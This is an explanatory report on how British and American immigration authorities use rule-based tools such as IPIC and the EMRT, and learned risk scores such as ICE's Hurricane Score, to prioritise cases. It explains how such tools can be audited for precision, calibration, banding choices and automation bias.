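# Case prioritisation and fraud scoring in immigration enforcement: how the tools direct investigators, and how to audit them

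## How immigration authorities choose which files to investigate

Immigration enforcement deals with people who are in a country without permission or who have broken the conditions of their permission. Most of that work follows case prioritisation, which means ordering files, or selecting some of them, for officials to work on. In Britain and the United States, software now does much of the selecting, either by applying conditions that officials wrote or by using statistical models fitted to past cases. The output ranges from a place in a queue to a suggestion that an officer consider a particular step against a particular person. Officials formally decide what happens, but only in the cases passed to them.

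The Home Office's *About us* page for Immigration Enforcement, a directorate of the British interior ministry, lists officers who visit homes and businesses, staff at reporting centres, caseworkers who move cases towards return, and investigators who pursue organised crime groups. Officers often first have to find out where a person lives now. Bancroft reported in *The Independent* that, in a sample of 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023, 1,369 had claims that had lapsed or stalled, and the Home Office did not know what had become of them.

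Fraud investigators examine whether a document, a marriage or a sponsoring employer is what the application claimed. Reporting conditions require a person to check in with the authorities on set dates. Detention means holding someone, usually while officials arrange a departure, and removal is an enforced departure. Many people leave voluntarily, which costs the state less.

### More files than investigators

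No authority has the staff to do all this for everyone in its records. *Immigration enforcement* (2020), by Britain's National Audit Office, gives the Home Office's estimate of demand as between 240,000 and 320,000 cases a year. The Home Office's enforcement directorate had about 5,000 staff in total. In the twelve months to November 2019 it returned, or helped to return, just over 13,100 people, roughly one for every nineteen cases on the department's central estimate of 250,000. That estimate excludes anyone who had had no contact with government in the previous two years, so the true number of cases is higher.

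Britain's Home Office has since moved 1,000 staff to returns and enforcement, and returns rose by 25% from 2023 to 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Home Office overview 2024-25* (2025). The Home Office's *Illegal working and enforcement activity to the end of September 2025* records more than 11,000 visits to businesses in a year, about 50% more than in the year before. With extra staff, the department can look at more files, but some still get no attention. In *An inspection of illegal working enforcement*, Neal (2024) quotes the department's position that, given the size of the problem, it "isn't feasible to just enforce".

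The numbers are starker in the United States, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps a "non-detained docket" of people who are subject to removal but not in its custody. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)* (2026), the docket held 7.3 million people in February 2026, about 1.6 million of them with final removal orders. About 180,000 are under closer supervision, and the others typically check in once a year. *ICE Deportation Operations* (2017), from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, covers visits to four field offices, where officers working on this docket had, on average, between about 1,700 and 10,000 people each. The docket was then less than a third of its present size.

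These figures overstate how much choice authorities have, because many files can't proceed while a hearing is pending or the country of origin won't take its citizens back. The National Audit Office found that in 2019 the Home Office released 62% of the detainees it had meant to remove. An authority therefore wants to know whether something is wrong with a file and whether an officer could act on it now, and a tool may rank files on either.

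### The path of one file

Immigration authorities use software in cases like this hypothetical one: a man came to Britain on a student visa that expired in March, and no system has a record of him leaving.

A visitor's file draws attention when someone, or an automatic check, notices that no departure was recorded. Other files start with a refused application, a conviction, a failed asylum claim or a phone call from a neighbour. Software already matches records from different systems at this stage, and a mistake made here stays in the file. The visitor may have flown home, for example, but the airline misspelled his name. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American docket includes people who have died or left the country without ICE knowing. Civil Service World's *NAO report highlights asylum system failings* quotes British auditors as saying it "remains impossible" to follow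 a person across Home Office, court and local authority systems with one identifier. Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes much of this software, refers in *Automating the hostile environment* to thousands of cases in which official records carried the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

A program then ranks every file that meets a given condition. If a person's file ranks near the bottom, the authorities may take no further action on it for years, even though no official decided to leave that person alone.

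A manager then shares out the work. The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) describes how managers filter the enforcement steps recommended by IPIC, the department's rule-based tool, and allocate them to work groups. The filter's effect on which files are investigated is easy to overlook. If a manager selects one type of case this week, files of every other type wait, however high their priority.

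An officer then opens the file. The screen may show a suggested step, some reasons for it, or only that this file is next, and the officer accepts or rejects what is shown. Officers may accept suggestions too readily, because people tend to follow automated output without giving due weight to contrary evidence, which researchers call automation bias. Accepting a suggestion in IPIC does not carry it out. Staff must still enter the action on the main casework system, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information rights regulator.

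Officers then begin the investigation itself. They check databases, send a letter, hold an interview at a reporting centre and may also make a visit. They use search and mapping tools to find addresses and pictures of premises. Neal, then chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the mandatory checks before a visit varied in quality between regions. Officers also relied on Google Maps, and his inspectors could not tell whether they had considered how old the images were.

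A file ends, or pauses, with an outcome. The person may already have left or may have a right to stay. Otherwise, they may be given reporting conditions, be detained, leave voluntarily or leave under escort. The outcome is not always recorded. British officers now carry a digital notebook with forms that run from the acceptance of an intelligence package to the result of the visit. If an authority keeps outcomes in a usable form, it can test a rule against them or fit a model to them, so the outcomes of past cases can affect who comes first on the next list.

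### Orderings, flags, scores, recommendations and decisions

People use several words loosely for what the software produces. An *ordering* is only a sequence, and a file can come first even if nothing is wrong with it. A *flag* is a yes-or-no output, such as pass or fail, that a program produces by applying a threshold or rule to a file. A *learned score* is a number from a model fitted to past cases, meant to track the chance of an outcome such as fraud or absconding (dropping out of contact with the authorities). A *recommendation* is a suggested step for a particular person, such as considering them for an interview. A *decision* changes a person's position, for instance by imposing a condition or ordering detention.

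Turning a score into a ranking, a flag or a recommendation takes little work and adds no new information about anyone. Sorting files by score produces a ranking. Setting a threshold, for example at 0.7, flags every file above it, and attaching "consider a visit" to the flag makes it a recommendation.

The tools also differ in how they produce their output. A *business rule* is a condition, written by people and not trained on data, that produces a recommendation by including or excluding files. The rule that lists the invented student might select people whose visa expired more than 90 days ago and who have no recorded departure and no pending application. Anyone allowed to read the rule can say why the student is on the list. A learned score comes from a procedure that compares many old files with their outcomes to work out how much weight each detail should have. Nobody chooses the weights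 directly, and they depend on which old files were used.

Commentators confuse rule-based tools with trained models. Devine calls IPIC "AI-powered" in *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*, but the Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that the tool "is not trained", and the regulator accepted this. On that account, IPIC is a set of written rules. Such a tool is not necessarily more accurate than a trained model, because a badly drafted rule picks out the wrong people every time it runs. An outsider would check a rule-based tool by reading its conditions and the data behind them. To check a trained model, they would also look at the past cases and the outcome it was fitted to.

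### The case for the tools

The Home Office told the regulator that business rules let staff spend their time on casework "rather than searching for the next suitable action or record to consider". This is plausible, since an officer who must find the next case among hundreds of thousands of records will spend hours on it and will probably end up with the cases that are easy to find. A program can also quickly go through every file again whenever the facts change. PublicTechnology's *Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (2023) quotes a procurement notice in which the department says it also uses IPIC to coordinate its services by "strategically prioritising and streaming" interventions.

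The size of these gains is less clear. In 2020 the department told the National Audit Office that its business rules could have "potentially transformational effects", but conceded that it was too early to assess them.

The other argument for a written rule is consistency, because two identical files get the same treatment in Croydon and in Glasgow. But someone has to decide which cases should come first. Reducing harm was part of the directorate's stated purpose, yet when the auditors asked staff what harm meant, the answers ranged from foreign offenders to human slavery to "we know it when we see it". Writing a rule forces someone to settle the question, which is a real gain, but if they get it wrong, everyone who follows the rule will make the same mistake.

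### What the tools replace

The main alternative in Britain has been the tip-off. *An inspection of the Home Office's approach to Illegal Working* (Bolt, 2019) examined 23,413 visits by enforcement teams between April 2015 and August 2018. Allegations, which the inspectors took to come from the public, prompted 55% of the visits, while database searches prompted 80 visits in all. The teams arrested 14,762 of the 83,855 people they met, or about 18%, though many of the others were presumably colleagues or customers who were never suspects.

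Restaurants and takeaways accounted for 44% of the visits, and nationals of Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and China made up 63% of the arrests. This pattern came partly from what the public chose to report and partly from managers who pressed teams to go after people they could realistically remove. Officers told the inspectors that they turned down allegations about other nationalities. Inspectors had already called the focus on the high street "self-reinforcing" in 2015, because the teams learned about the places they went to and little about anywhere else. Bolt also heard that nobody recorded the outcomes of specific intelligence reports, so neither the intelligence staff nor the enforcement teams could say which kinds of tip-off were useful.

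First come, first served also gives more attention to people who keep their appointments than to people who stop coming, which is nearly the opposite of what an enforcement agency would choose. At the field offices that the DHS Office of Inspector General visited, supervisors said they assigned cases "arbitrarily", and officers spent the time they had on scheduled check-ins, unannounced visits and phone calls. One officer was responsible for people whom ICE had flagged as national security risks and for about 6,000 juveniles, but spent most of the working day on the 150 juveniles in detention.

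An officer's hunch is harder to judge because it leaves little written record, but it can be useful because a good officer has local knowledge that no database holds. In a Scottish pilot, officers got direct access to the intelligence system to develop their own leads. A regional director told Bolt's inspectors that this had produced "good returns", but he was describing his own service, and the report gives no figures for the pilot.

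Authorities also select by broad policy, without ranking individuals. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a policy from 2019 to January 2021 of acting against every removable noncitizen, and a policy from September 2021 that put threats to national security, public safety and border security first. In October 2025 Britain selected by trade. The Home Office's *Illegal working and enforcement activity between 1 October and 31 October 2025* reports 1,737 visits to mini-marts, barbershops, nail bars and similar businesses, with 693 arrests, or about 0.4 per visit, compared with roughly 0.7 over the year to September. The comparison is crude, because the National Crime Agency led the October operation and may have had other aims, but it suggests that selecting a whole trade is an imprecise way to find people.

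### A worked example with 10,000 files

Any judgement about a tool therefore depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, an authority holds 10,000 files, and 200 of them contain a breach. The *base rate*, the share of all files that contain a breach, is 2%. Officers can investigate 1,000 files. The tool flags exactly 1,000, and 120 of those contain a breach.

| | Real breach | No breach | Total |
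|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,920 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Suppose 200 files contain a breach, and a tool flags 1,000 files, of which 120 contain one. The tool's *precision*, the share of flagged files that contain a breach, is 12% (120 out of 1,000). Its *recall*, the share of files with a breach that it flags, is 60% (120 out of 200). The tool wrongly flags 880 people and misses 80 breaches.

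If officers drew 1,000 files at random, they would expect to find 20 breaches (2%). The tool finds six times as many in the same number of files, but 88% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. The tool wrongly flags only 9% of the files without a breach (880 of 9,800) and correctly flags 60% of those with one, but there are forty-nine files without a breach for every file with one, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. If only 50 of the 10,000 files contained a breach and the tool's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 920 files, 30 of them correctly, and precision would drop to just over 3%.

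Precision also depends on how many files officers investigate. If they have capacity for 1,000 files but only 200 involve breaches, even a perfect tool cannot exceed 20% precision unless officers stop before investigating all 1,000. A shorter list usually has higher precision and lower recall, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without the length of the list.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, since no authority selects files that way. Suppose officers following tip-offs would have found 90 real breaches in 1,000 files. The tool would then find only a third more breaches than tip-offs, compared with six times as many as random choice. If tip-offs would have found 130, the tool would find fewer breaches than they do, even though its own figures have not changed. The two methods might also find different people, in which case a mixture could find more breaches than either alone.

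The percentages also depend on what the authority is looking for. In fraud work, it looks for false documents or sham marriages, and a wrong flag affects an honest person. In returns work, nearly everyone in the pool may lack permission to stay, and the authority looks for cases in which the suggested step makes sense now. A wrong recommendation there may mean an interview for someone with an appeal pending. The consequences of the 880 errors also vary widely, from an officer spending a few minutes on a file before closing it to a team arriving at the door of someone with every right to be there.

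## Rule-based recommendations in British casework

British immigration officers use IPIC, a rule-based tool that recommends enforcement steps for named people. The Home Office piloted it in 2016 and later rolled it out more widely. According to Devine, it manages the cases of roughly 41,000 people who may face removal. IPIC applies conditions that officials wrote by hand and uses no machine learning, so most of what follows concerns the design of queues, filters and buttons.

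The Home Office described the tool in 2024 to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of its internal documents. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the description at length. The main critical account comes from Privacy International, which obtained redacted manuals, training guides and an impact assessment. The annexes to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include a manual for managers, another for caseworkers, and guides for units such as Reporting and Offender Management and the Interventions and Sanctions Directorate. The Home Office and Privacy International mostly agree on which buttons officers press, but disagree about how the buttons affect officers' judgement.

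### From a condition to a recommendation

A hypothetical business rule might recommend an interview about voluntary return for anyone who has no current permission to stay and attended their last reporting appointment, unless they have an appeal pending or a medical barrier to travel. The program would check every record against these four conditions, and might recommend 5,000 interviews from 50,000 records.

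This procedure does not estimate how likely anyone is to go home. A person who overstayed by a week and a person who overstayed by ten years get the same recommendation if they meet the same conditions. Officials have to write another rule to put one before the other, and the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC does return its results in a prioritised order.

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* lists five kinds of decision that the recommendations inform: detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments. A mistake does far more harm in some of these than in others. Someone who gets a letter about voluntary departure by mistake can ignore it, but a wrong referral may have effects outside the Home Office. Wilson Solicitors, a law firm that supplied evidence for the complaint, says the bodies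 receiving referrals may restrict a person's access to services and benefits.

IPIC both prioritises cases and recommends actions on them, but the Home Office gave the ICO two descriptions of its recommendations that don't quite match. In the first, a rule recommends the next immigration action for an officer to consider. In the second, IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up to move it towards a conclusion. The first is closer to what officers do on the screen, because the department defines accepting a recommendation as agreeing that a particular action is appropriate.

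### The data behind the rules

IPIC works with a database called TRAM. Its inputs include names, dates of birth, gender and nationality, and details of detention, health, vulnerabilities and criminal convictions. For people the Home Office tracks by GPS, they include the tracking data. Privacy International also found "associations data" among the inputs, meaning links between a person and others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system.

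Some of this information protects people. A rule can exclude someone who is too ill to travel only if the database has a field for illness, so deleting that field would lead to more wrong recommendations. Privacy International argues that the Home Office has not shown why the tools need so much sensitive data, or set a limit on what they use. The two points are compatible because medical information is useful for a rule about travel but not for one that looks for out-of-date addresses. An assessment would therefore have to examine each rule separately.

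Data on a person's associations is harder to defend as a protection. If a rule gives priority to people with links to offenders, a man with a clean record may move up the list because his brother is an offender. Privacy International argues that this can discriminate indirectly, because some groups are already overrepresented in police and court data. The practical effect depends on which rules use the links and how, which the published summaries don't explain.

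Blank fields cause a less obvious problem. In the invented rule above, the program leaves out a person with no recorded attendance at a reporting centre, because they fail an inclusion condition, but keeps in a person with no recorded appeal, because they pass an exclusion condition. The appeal field is blank both when there is no appeal and when nobody has entered it yet, so the program treats the two cases alike. If a solicitor lodges an appeal on Monday, the rule runs on Tuesday and a clerk records the appeal on Thursday, the client gets a recommendation that the rule's author never intended, even if the author wrote the condition correctly.

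The Home Office told the ICO that it also uses the data to analyse performance so that it can improve workflow and inform policy and guidance, and that it does not anonymise the input data for this. Privacy International adds that the department may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting the rest of a person's information.

### Managers narrow the list first

The Home Office runs each rule over the widest possible pool of records and leaves managers to narrow the results with work groups and filters to suit operational demands. The ten filtering criteria include location, age and nationality.

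In the invented example, the rule produced 5,000 recommendations. Suppose a team can review 100 of them this week, and its manager filters the list for one nationality, which accounts for 400 of the recommendations. Before the filter, a person on the list had a 2% chance of review that week, on average. Afterwards, people of the chosen nationality have a 25% chance and everyone else has none. The rule has not changed, and someone who read only the rule would find no mention of nationality.

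A manager may have a practical reason to filter cases by nationality, such as a consulate offering interview slots for its own citizens or a country starting to accept returns after years of refusing them. Privacy International argues that this filtering may amount to direct discrimination, since it can lead officials to treat people less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The Home Office says it processes biographical data in line with its equality impact assessment. To judge between these positions, an outsider would need to know which filters managers applied, when and why. A general assessment of the tool can't provide this information, because managers choose the filters each time they hand out work.

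In arguing for secrecy, the Home Office told the ICO that the parts of the user guides on work groups and filters could reveal which types of case it had prioritised or was about to prioritise. It also said that a person who knew the criteria could make their case "extremely low priority" and so in effect evade enforcement. If that is right, a low place on the list can determine whether someone faces enforcement, at least for as long as their case stays there.

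Once the manager has set up the work, a caseworker can use a function called "get next" to receive the next case. The advantage over an open list is that officers can't pick the files that look easiest, but they also don't see the files that the filter removed. They can reject a recommendation they disagree with, but the tool has no function for putting a different person first.

### Accept, reject or hold

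On the review screen, the officer can accept, reject or hold a recommendation. Accepting records that the recommended action is appropriate for this person, rejecting records that it is not, and holding leaves the matter open. The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think are wrong and that the user guides make this clear. The ICO, which had read the withheld material in full, accepted this.

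The screen treats the two answers differently:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer records | The action is appropriate | The action is not appropriate |
| Reason required | No | Yes |
| Time to change the answer, under the returns rules | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International calls these differences "design nudges", meaning features that make one choice easier than another. In its first account of the tool, it asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations because that takes less work. Suppose an officer reviews 60 recommendations in a day and thinks 12 of them are wrong. If each rejection takes three minutes longer than an acceptance, rejecting all 12 adds 36 minutes to the day, and an officer who finds more mistakes loses more time.

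The Home Office says that officers' reasons for rejecting recommendations help it find faulty rules, which is a sensible use for them. If 30 officers reject recommendations from one rule and all write that the person has an appeal pending, the rule is probably missing an exclusion or reading a field that nobody updates. A count of rejections alone would reveal a problem with the rule but not its cause.

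The department could meet that aim and still ask officers for a reason, even a short one, when they accept a recommendation. Now, it can learn only from the mistakes that officers notice. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If officers catch 60, the department receives 60 explanations. Officers accept the other 40 without recording a reason, so these look the same as the 900 correct ones. If officers later become less attentive and catch only 20, the rejection rate falls from 6% to 2%, and the rule appears to have improved.

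Managers in one unit have instructions to report when "too many cases have been rejected". The instruction could help reveal a faulty rule, which can cause a sudden rise in rejections, and it fits the Home Office's account of why it collects reasons. But caseworkers who know that a high count will be reported to senior staff may also become reluctant to reject recommendations. A check on rejections alone would not detect an office where caseworkers accepted every recommendation.

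The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Privacy International's reference to "punishing targets" does not necessarily contradict this, because an office without such targets can still expect officers to get through a certain number of cases. In that case, giving the quickest answer would help an officer meet the expectation. The design of the screen cannot show whether officers actually accept too many recommendations, and a later section covers the evidence on that.

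There may also be an innocent reason why officers have 5 days to change an acceptance but 20 to change a rejection. An accepted recommendation may lead to a letter or an interview within days, and if officers could still change the record after that, it might no longer match what had happened. A rejection sets nothing in motion, so leaving it open to change does less harm. But the shorter limit is awkward for the person concerned. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation on the first of the month and evidence of an appeal arrives on the tenth, the caseworker can no longer change the answer in IPIC and has to stop the action some other way. A rejection made on the same day could still be changed to an acceptance.

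### Where the two accounts conflict

The Home Office argues that IPIC does not make decisions because staff must make a separate entry in the core casework systems. Privacy International argues from the same documents that the two British tools may "assist or even replace human decision-making", and that people may accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The second entry is an obstacle to full automation, because clicking "accept" does not by itself remove anyone from the country. How much it protects people depends on what happens between the click and the entry. If a different officer opens the full file and considers the step afresh, the person gets two reviews. If the same officer only copies the accepted action from one screen to another, they will probably miss any mistake they missed the first time. The Home Office's statement to the ICO that staff must make the entry is compatible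 with either practice.

The extra step also does nothing for people whom the rules or filters leave out. The Home Office told the ICO that a person reviews all IPIC recommendations "where a Home Office decision is made that would impact an irregular migrant". That covers recommendations that lead somewhere. It does not cover a person who might have wanted help with a voluntary return and never came up in the queue. (Whether any of this makes IPIC a decision-maker in law is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

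Which decisions the tool affects is also in dispute. The Home Office said that business rules play no part in applications to enter or stay, removal directions, the grant of immigration bail or the choice of bail conditions. Immigration bail allows a person who could be detained to live outside detention, usually with conditions. Privacy International, however, found training materials that refer to recommendations about bail conditions, returns and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before it left the EU apply to stay.

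Both statements could be true, since a rule might suggest that an officer review someone's reporting conditions without suggesting what the new ones should be. The Home Office also told the ICO that the list of decisions came from the requester and that many other kinds of casework fall outside that list. The ICO rejected the argument that the training guide showed a broader use. Its ruling deserves some weight because it had seen the withheld passages, but it was ruling on an information request and did not set out to observe officers at work or test recommendations against files.

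### Rules that people write still need oversight

Home Office staff develop IPIC's rules, and the department says the tool "is not trained". A set of written conditions that returns results in order is close to a basic sorting algorithm, though Devine calls IPIC AI and contrasts it with earlier tools that worked more like such algorithms. Privacy International called IPIC an AI tool in its first article and later described its recommendations as "based on predefined 'business rules'". The later description is better because it fits the Home Office's account.

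With written rules, people who have access can trace a recommendation back to the conditions behind it. Several problems remain even so.

Somebody has to choose every number in a rule. If a rule selects people whose permission ran out more than 90 days ago, it includes a person at day 91 but not a person at day 89. The official who chose 90 may have had a good reason, or may have picked it because it is a round number. A statistical model at least has to fit the cases it learned from, whereas a threshold set by hand can stay in place for years without anyone comparing it with results.

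Rules also go out of date. If Parliament creates a new right to remain, or a court suspends returns to a country, the rules keep recommending the old steps until someone adds an exclusion. The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year, so an error that nobody reports could in principle last for months. Caseworkers who know about the change would presumably reject the outdated recommendations, which is one of the better arguments for the reject button and the box for reasons.

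Rules can be harder to understand in combination than individually. One person may meet the conditions for both a voluntary return interview and a referral to another department. The system then needs a way to decide which recommendation comes first, and that order may affect the person's treatment more than either rule does. A set of 40 rules contains 780 pairs to check, not counting the effects of any filters. Most pairs will never conflict, but people who write separate rules may not know which ones do.

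A rule is easy to explain only to someone who can see it, and the Home Office has withheld many details on the ground that people could use them to avoid enforcement. Someone who receives a letter because of a faulty condition is therefore in much the same position as someone selected by an opaque model. They can tell the officer that they have an appeal pending, but they cannot object that the rule ignored appeals, because they do not know what it checked.

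Some commentators find the absence of machine learning reassuring. It does help transparency within the department, but it gives less assurance that officers won't simply defer to the recommendations. An officer who sees a recommended step with an accept button may not know or care whether it came from a rule or a model, and the time pressure is the same either way.

### The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool

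The Home Office has used a second tool, the EMRT, for people on immigration bail who wear GPS ankle tags. Officials review every three months whether the tracking is still appropriate, and the EMRT supports that review. Its recommendations directly concern a restriction the person already lives under, so it raises the same problems as IPIC in a more serious form.

The tool calculates a harm score, which has five tiers. Privacy International says the score sets the minimum time that a person must wear an ankle tag before the Home Office may move them to a "non-fitted device", a tracker that they carry instead of wearing. Elsewhere in the same account, the group says the score determines the total time a person spends on both devices. If the second description is right, the score determines when tracking ends as well as when a person may move to the lighter form of tracking.

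The tool then gives a red or green output, recommending either keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a non-fitted device (NFD). It cannot recommend ending electronic monitoring (EM). Three review forms in the published annexes follow the same pattern, with the titles "EM Maintained", "NFD Suitable" and "Already on NFD".

A reviewer may think that a woman's mental health has become so poor that the Home Office should stop tracking her. If the tool recommends keeping her tag, the reviewer can reject that, but the alternative offered is a different tracker. If it recommends the different tracker, rejecting that seems to return her to the tag. Neither accepting nor rejecting the recommendation records the reviewer's view that tracking should stop. Privacy International argues that people on tags would expect a human reviewer to consider whether tracking is appropriate at all. The tool's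 options leave that question out, so a conscientious reviewer would have to raise it elsewhere.

Rejecting a recommendation in IPIC usually prevents a new step. The EMRT deals with a restriction already in force, which a delay or an unexamined acceptance can prolong. The tagged person therefore depends more on the reviewer's willingness to consider more than the tool's output.

Privacy International found an unpublished policy that seems to treat periods when a tag is out of contact as breaches of bail conditions, and says that the EMRT uses these periods to assess compliance. A tag may lose contact because of tampering, a flat battery or a weak signal. If the tool counts all of these alike, a person with a faulty device looks less compliant and may stay on the tag for longer, which gives the device more time to fail. The person can't easily contest this without knowing that the Home Office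 has recorded a breach.

Officials can produce a harm score without a statistical model by assigning points to each kind of offence and adding them up. Privacy International discusses both tools under the heading of business rules, and nothing in its account suggests that the Home Office fitted the EMRT to past cases. The tiers may correspond to measured differences in harm, such as more frequent reoffending in the fifth tier than in the first, or they may only reflect how serious officials think various offences are. The Home Office ought to be able to say which is true if the score determines how long someone wears a tag.

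According to Privacy International, the Home Office carried out no separate data protection impact assessment for the EMRT and relied on the one for IPIC, arguing that the two tools have similar functions. This is hard to reconcile with the department's statement to the ICO that IPIC's rules are not used to decide a person's bail conditions, because tracking is a bail condition and the EMRT recommends which form it should take. If the tools are alike, the statement about IPIC gives an incomplete picture of how the department uses such rules. If they differ on this point, the IPIC assessment did not examine the EMRT's most important function.

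Officials used the EMRT in 1,768 quarterly reviews from May to August 2023, or about 440 a month if it ran throughout. The Home Office has stated that it withdrew the tool that August. A 2024 letter in Wilson Solicitors' evidence appears to contradict this, and Privacy International's complaint of August 2025 treats the EMRT as still in use. Someone may have reused old wording in the letter, or the department may have dropped the red and green outputs but kept the harm score, or it may have continued to use the tool.

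The tool's effects could have continued even if officials had withdrawn it completely. If a harm score from July 2023 set the minimum time a person had to wear an ankle tag, that period could have continued after officials stopped using the tool, unless someone reviewed the 1,768 results.

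## Learned risk scores and ranked leads in the United States

The harm score in Britain's tagging tool may be just a sum of points that officials assigned. In the United States, ICE's Hurricane Score was instead learned from past cases. From February 2019, ICE used it to rate people under supervision from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to abscond. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), listed the score as retired in July 2026. ICE also uses ELITE, an app from the data-analysis company Palantir that maps possible targets and rates how reliable their addresses are.

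### How analysts build a learned score

To predict which of the people it supervises will drop out of contact, an authority first needs a definition that lets its analysts mark every old case yes or no, such as "missed every check-in for 60 days". The analysts then collect closed cases with recorded outcomes and choose the features, the facts about each case that the model may use. Each feature has to be something an officer would have known before the outcome. A field such as "passed to the fugitive team" would predict absconding almost perfectly in the old files, but only because officers fill it in after someone has gone.

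The analysts then fit a model. A common choice, logistic regression, adds up weighted features and turns the total into a chance between 0 and 1. An invented model with two features might look like this:

total = −3 + 0.8 × (missed check-ins) − 0.05 × (months in the programme)

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Someone who has spent ten months in the programme and missed no check-ins has a total of −3.5, which gives a predicted chance of 3%. The chance is 13% with two missed check-ins and 43% with four. The analysts' software finds the weights 0.8 and 0.05 by searching for the values that make the outcomes in the old files most likely.

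Before anyone uses the model, the analysts should check its *calibration*, meaning whether its predicted chances match the actual rates, on cases they did not use to fit it. If 1,000 people in those cases each had a predicted chance of absconding of about 10%, roughly 100 should have absconded. If only 50 did, the model overstates the risk by a factor of two for people scored near 10%.

If 6% of people in a programme abscond, a model that gives everybody a 6% chance of absconding is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to look at first. A model can also be calibrated on average while overstating the risk for women and understating it for men, so analysts need to check calibration within groups as well.

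### Cutting the scale into bands

Officers rarely see the predicted chance itself. Analysts usually cut the scale into bands, and where they cut it affects who gets attention. Suppose a well-calibrated model covers 10,000 people:

| Predicted chance of absconding | People | Number who will abscond |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 6,000 | 120 |
| 5% to under 10% | 2,000 | 140 |
| 10% to under 15% | 1,000 | 120 |
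| 15% to under 20% | 600 | 102 |
| 20% or more | 400 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 602 |

If the top band starts at a 20% predicted chance of absconding and officers review everyone in it, they look at 400 people, 30% of whom will abscond, and reach a fifth of all future absconders. If the analysts lower the threshold to 15%, officers look at 1,000 people and reach 37% of future absconders, but precision falls from 30% to 22%. Of the 600 people added, 498 would have stayed in contact. A woman with a predicted chance of 16% moves into the top band although nothing about her has changed.

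How analysts divide the scale into bands matters even more than the exact edge of each band. If they give each band an equal share of the scale (0 to 20%, 20% to 40% and so on), 9,600 of the 10,000 people would score 1. If they instead put a fifth of the people in each band, 2,000 people would score 5, and 83% of them would never abscond. An officer who sees only a "5" can't tell which method the analysts used.

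### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score covered people in ICE's Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, who live in the community while their cases proceed. ICE tracks them with GPS devices or a phone app called SmartLINK. According to *Hurricane Score*, the tool's entry in DHS's inventory of AI systems, officers periodically reviewed each case to decide whether to change the level of supervision. An officer or analyst entered facts ICE already held about the person, and the model returned a risk score, with 5 the highest.

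DHS calls it a "quasi-binomial" model that ICE trained on inactive cases from the same programme. Such a model is usually very similar to the logistic regression above and gives the same predictions, but it allows outcomes to vary more than chance alone would explain. This changes how certain analysts can be about each weight.

The department described the inputs in general terms in the inventory, which mentions case management details and the participant's actions, and lists sex and age as the demographic variables. DHS's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, was a little more specific in a letter, naming the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person has a travel document (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*).

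The effect of holding a travel document is the least obvious of these. Someone with a valid passport is easier to deport and so may have more reason to disappear, but they may also have cooperated with officials to get it. The fitted weight would show which effect was stronger in the old cases, but DHS has not disclosed it in either description. Whether someone holds a document may also depend on how readily their consulate issues one, so the variable could partly indicate nationality, which is not among the listed variables.

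DHS's answers on safeguards were mostly short:

| Safeguard | DHS's answer |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes |
| Independent review | Yes, by the chief AI officer |
| Monitoring after deployment | Yes, sufficient |
| Training for operators | Yes, sufficient |
| Fail-safe | Not applicable |
| Appeal by the person scored | Law, operational limits or government guidance rule it out |

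The reviewer may have been independent of the developers but worked for the same department. The answer on appeals does not separate its three possible reasons, although a legal bar is very different from an operational inconvenience. The entry contains no accuracy figures, cut-offs for the five bands, weights or dates for the training cases, so someone outside DHS can't work out whether a person rated 5 had a 17% or an 80% chance of absconding.

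Hysen wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and that officers considered it among other information. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, the immigrant rights group that received the letter, told the Associated Press that people scored as flight risks are more likely to remain in detention. However, DHS described using the score only for people who had already joined a programme outside detention. The department did acknowledge that false positives were a risk and that a wrong score might lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.

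DHS has not explained why it retired the tool. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guesses that it "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". She may be right, but DHS could also have had other reasons, such as cost or a change of policy. Officers had been able to use the tool for about seven years before it was retired, and any stricter supervision they imposed with its help would not have ended automatically.

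### What "absconded" records

DHS's inventory entry does not define absconding, and other accounts differ on what the score predicts. Parvini and colleagues, citing Hysen's letter, report that it estimated the risk that someone would fail to check in with ICE officers. A letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024), written on behalf of members of Congress, describes a prediction that someone will not comply with electronic monitoring. FedScoop refers to people who may leave secretly and evade detection.

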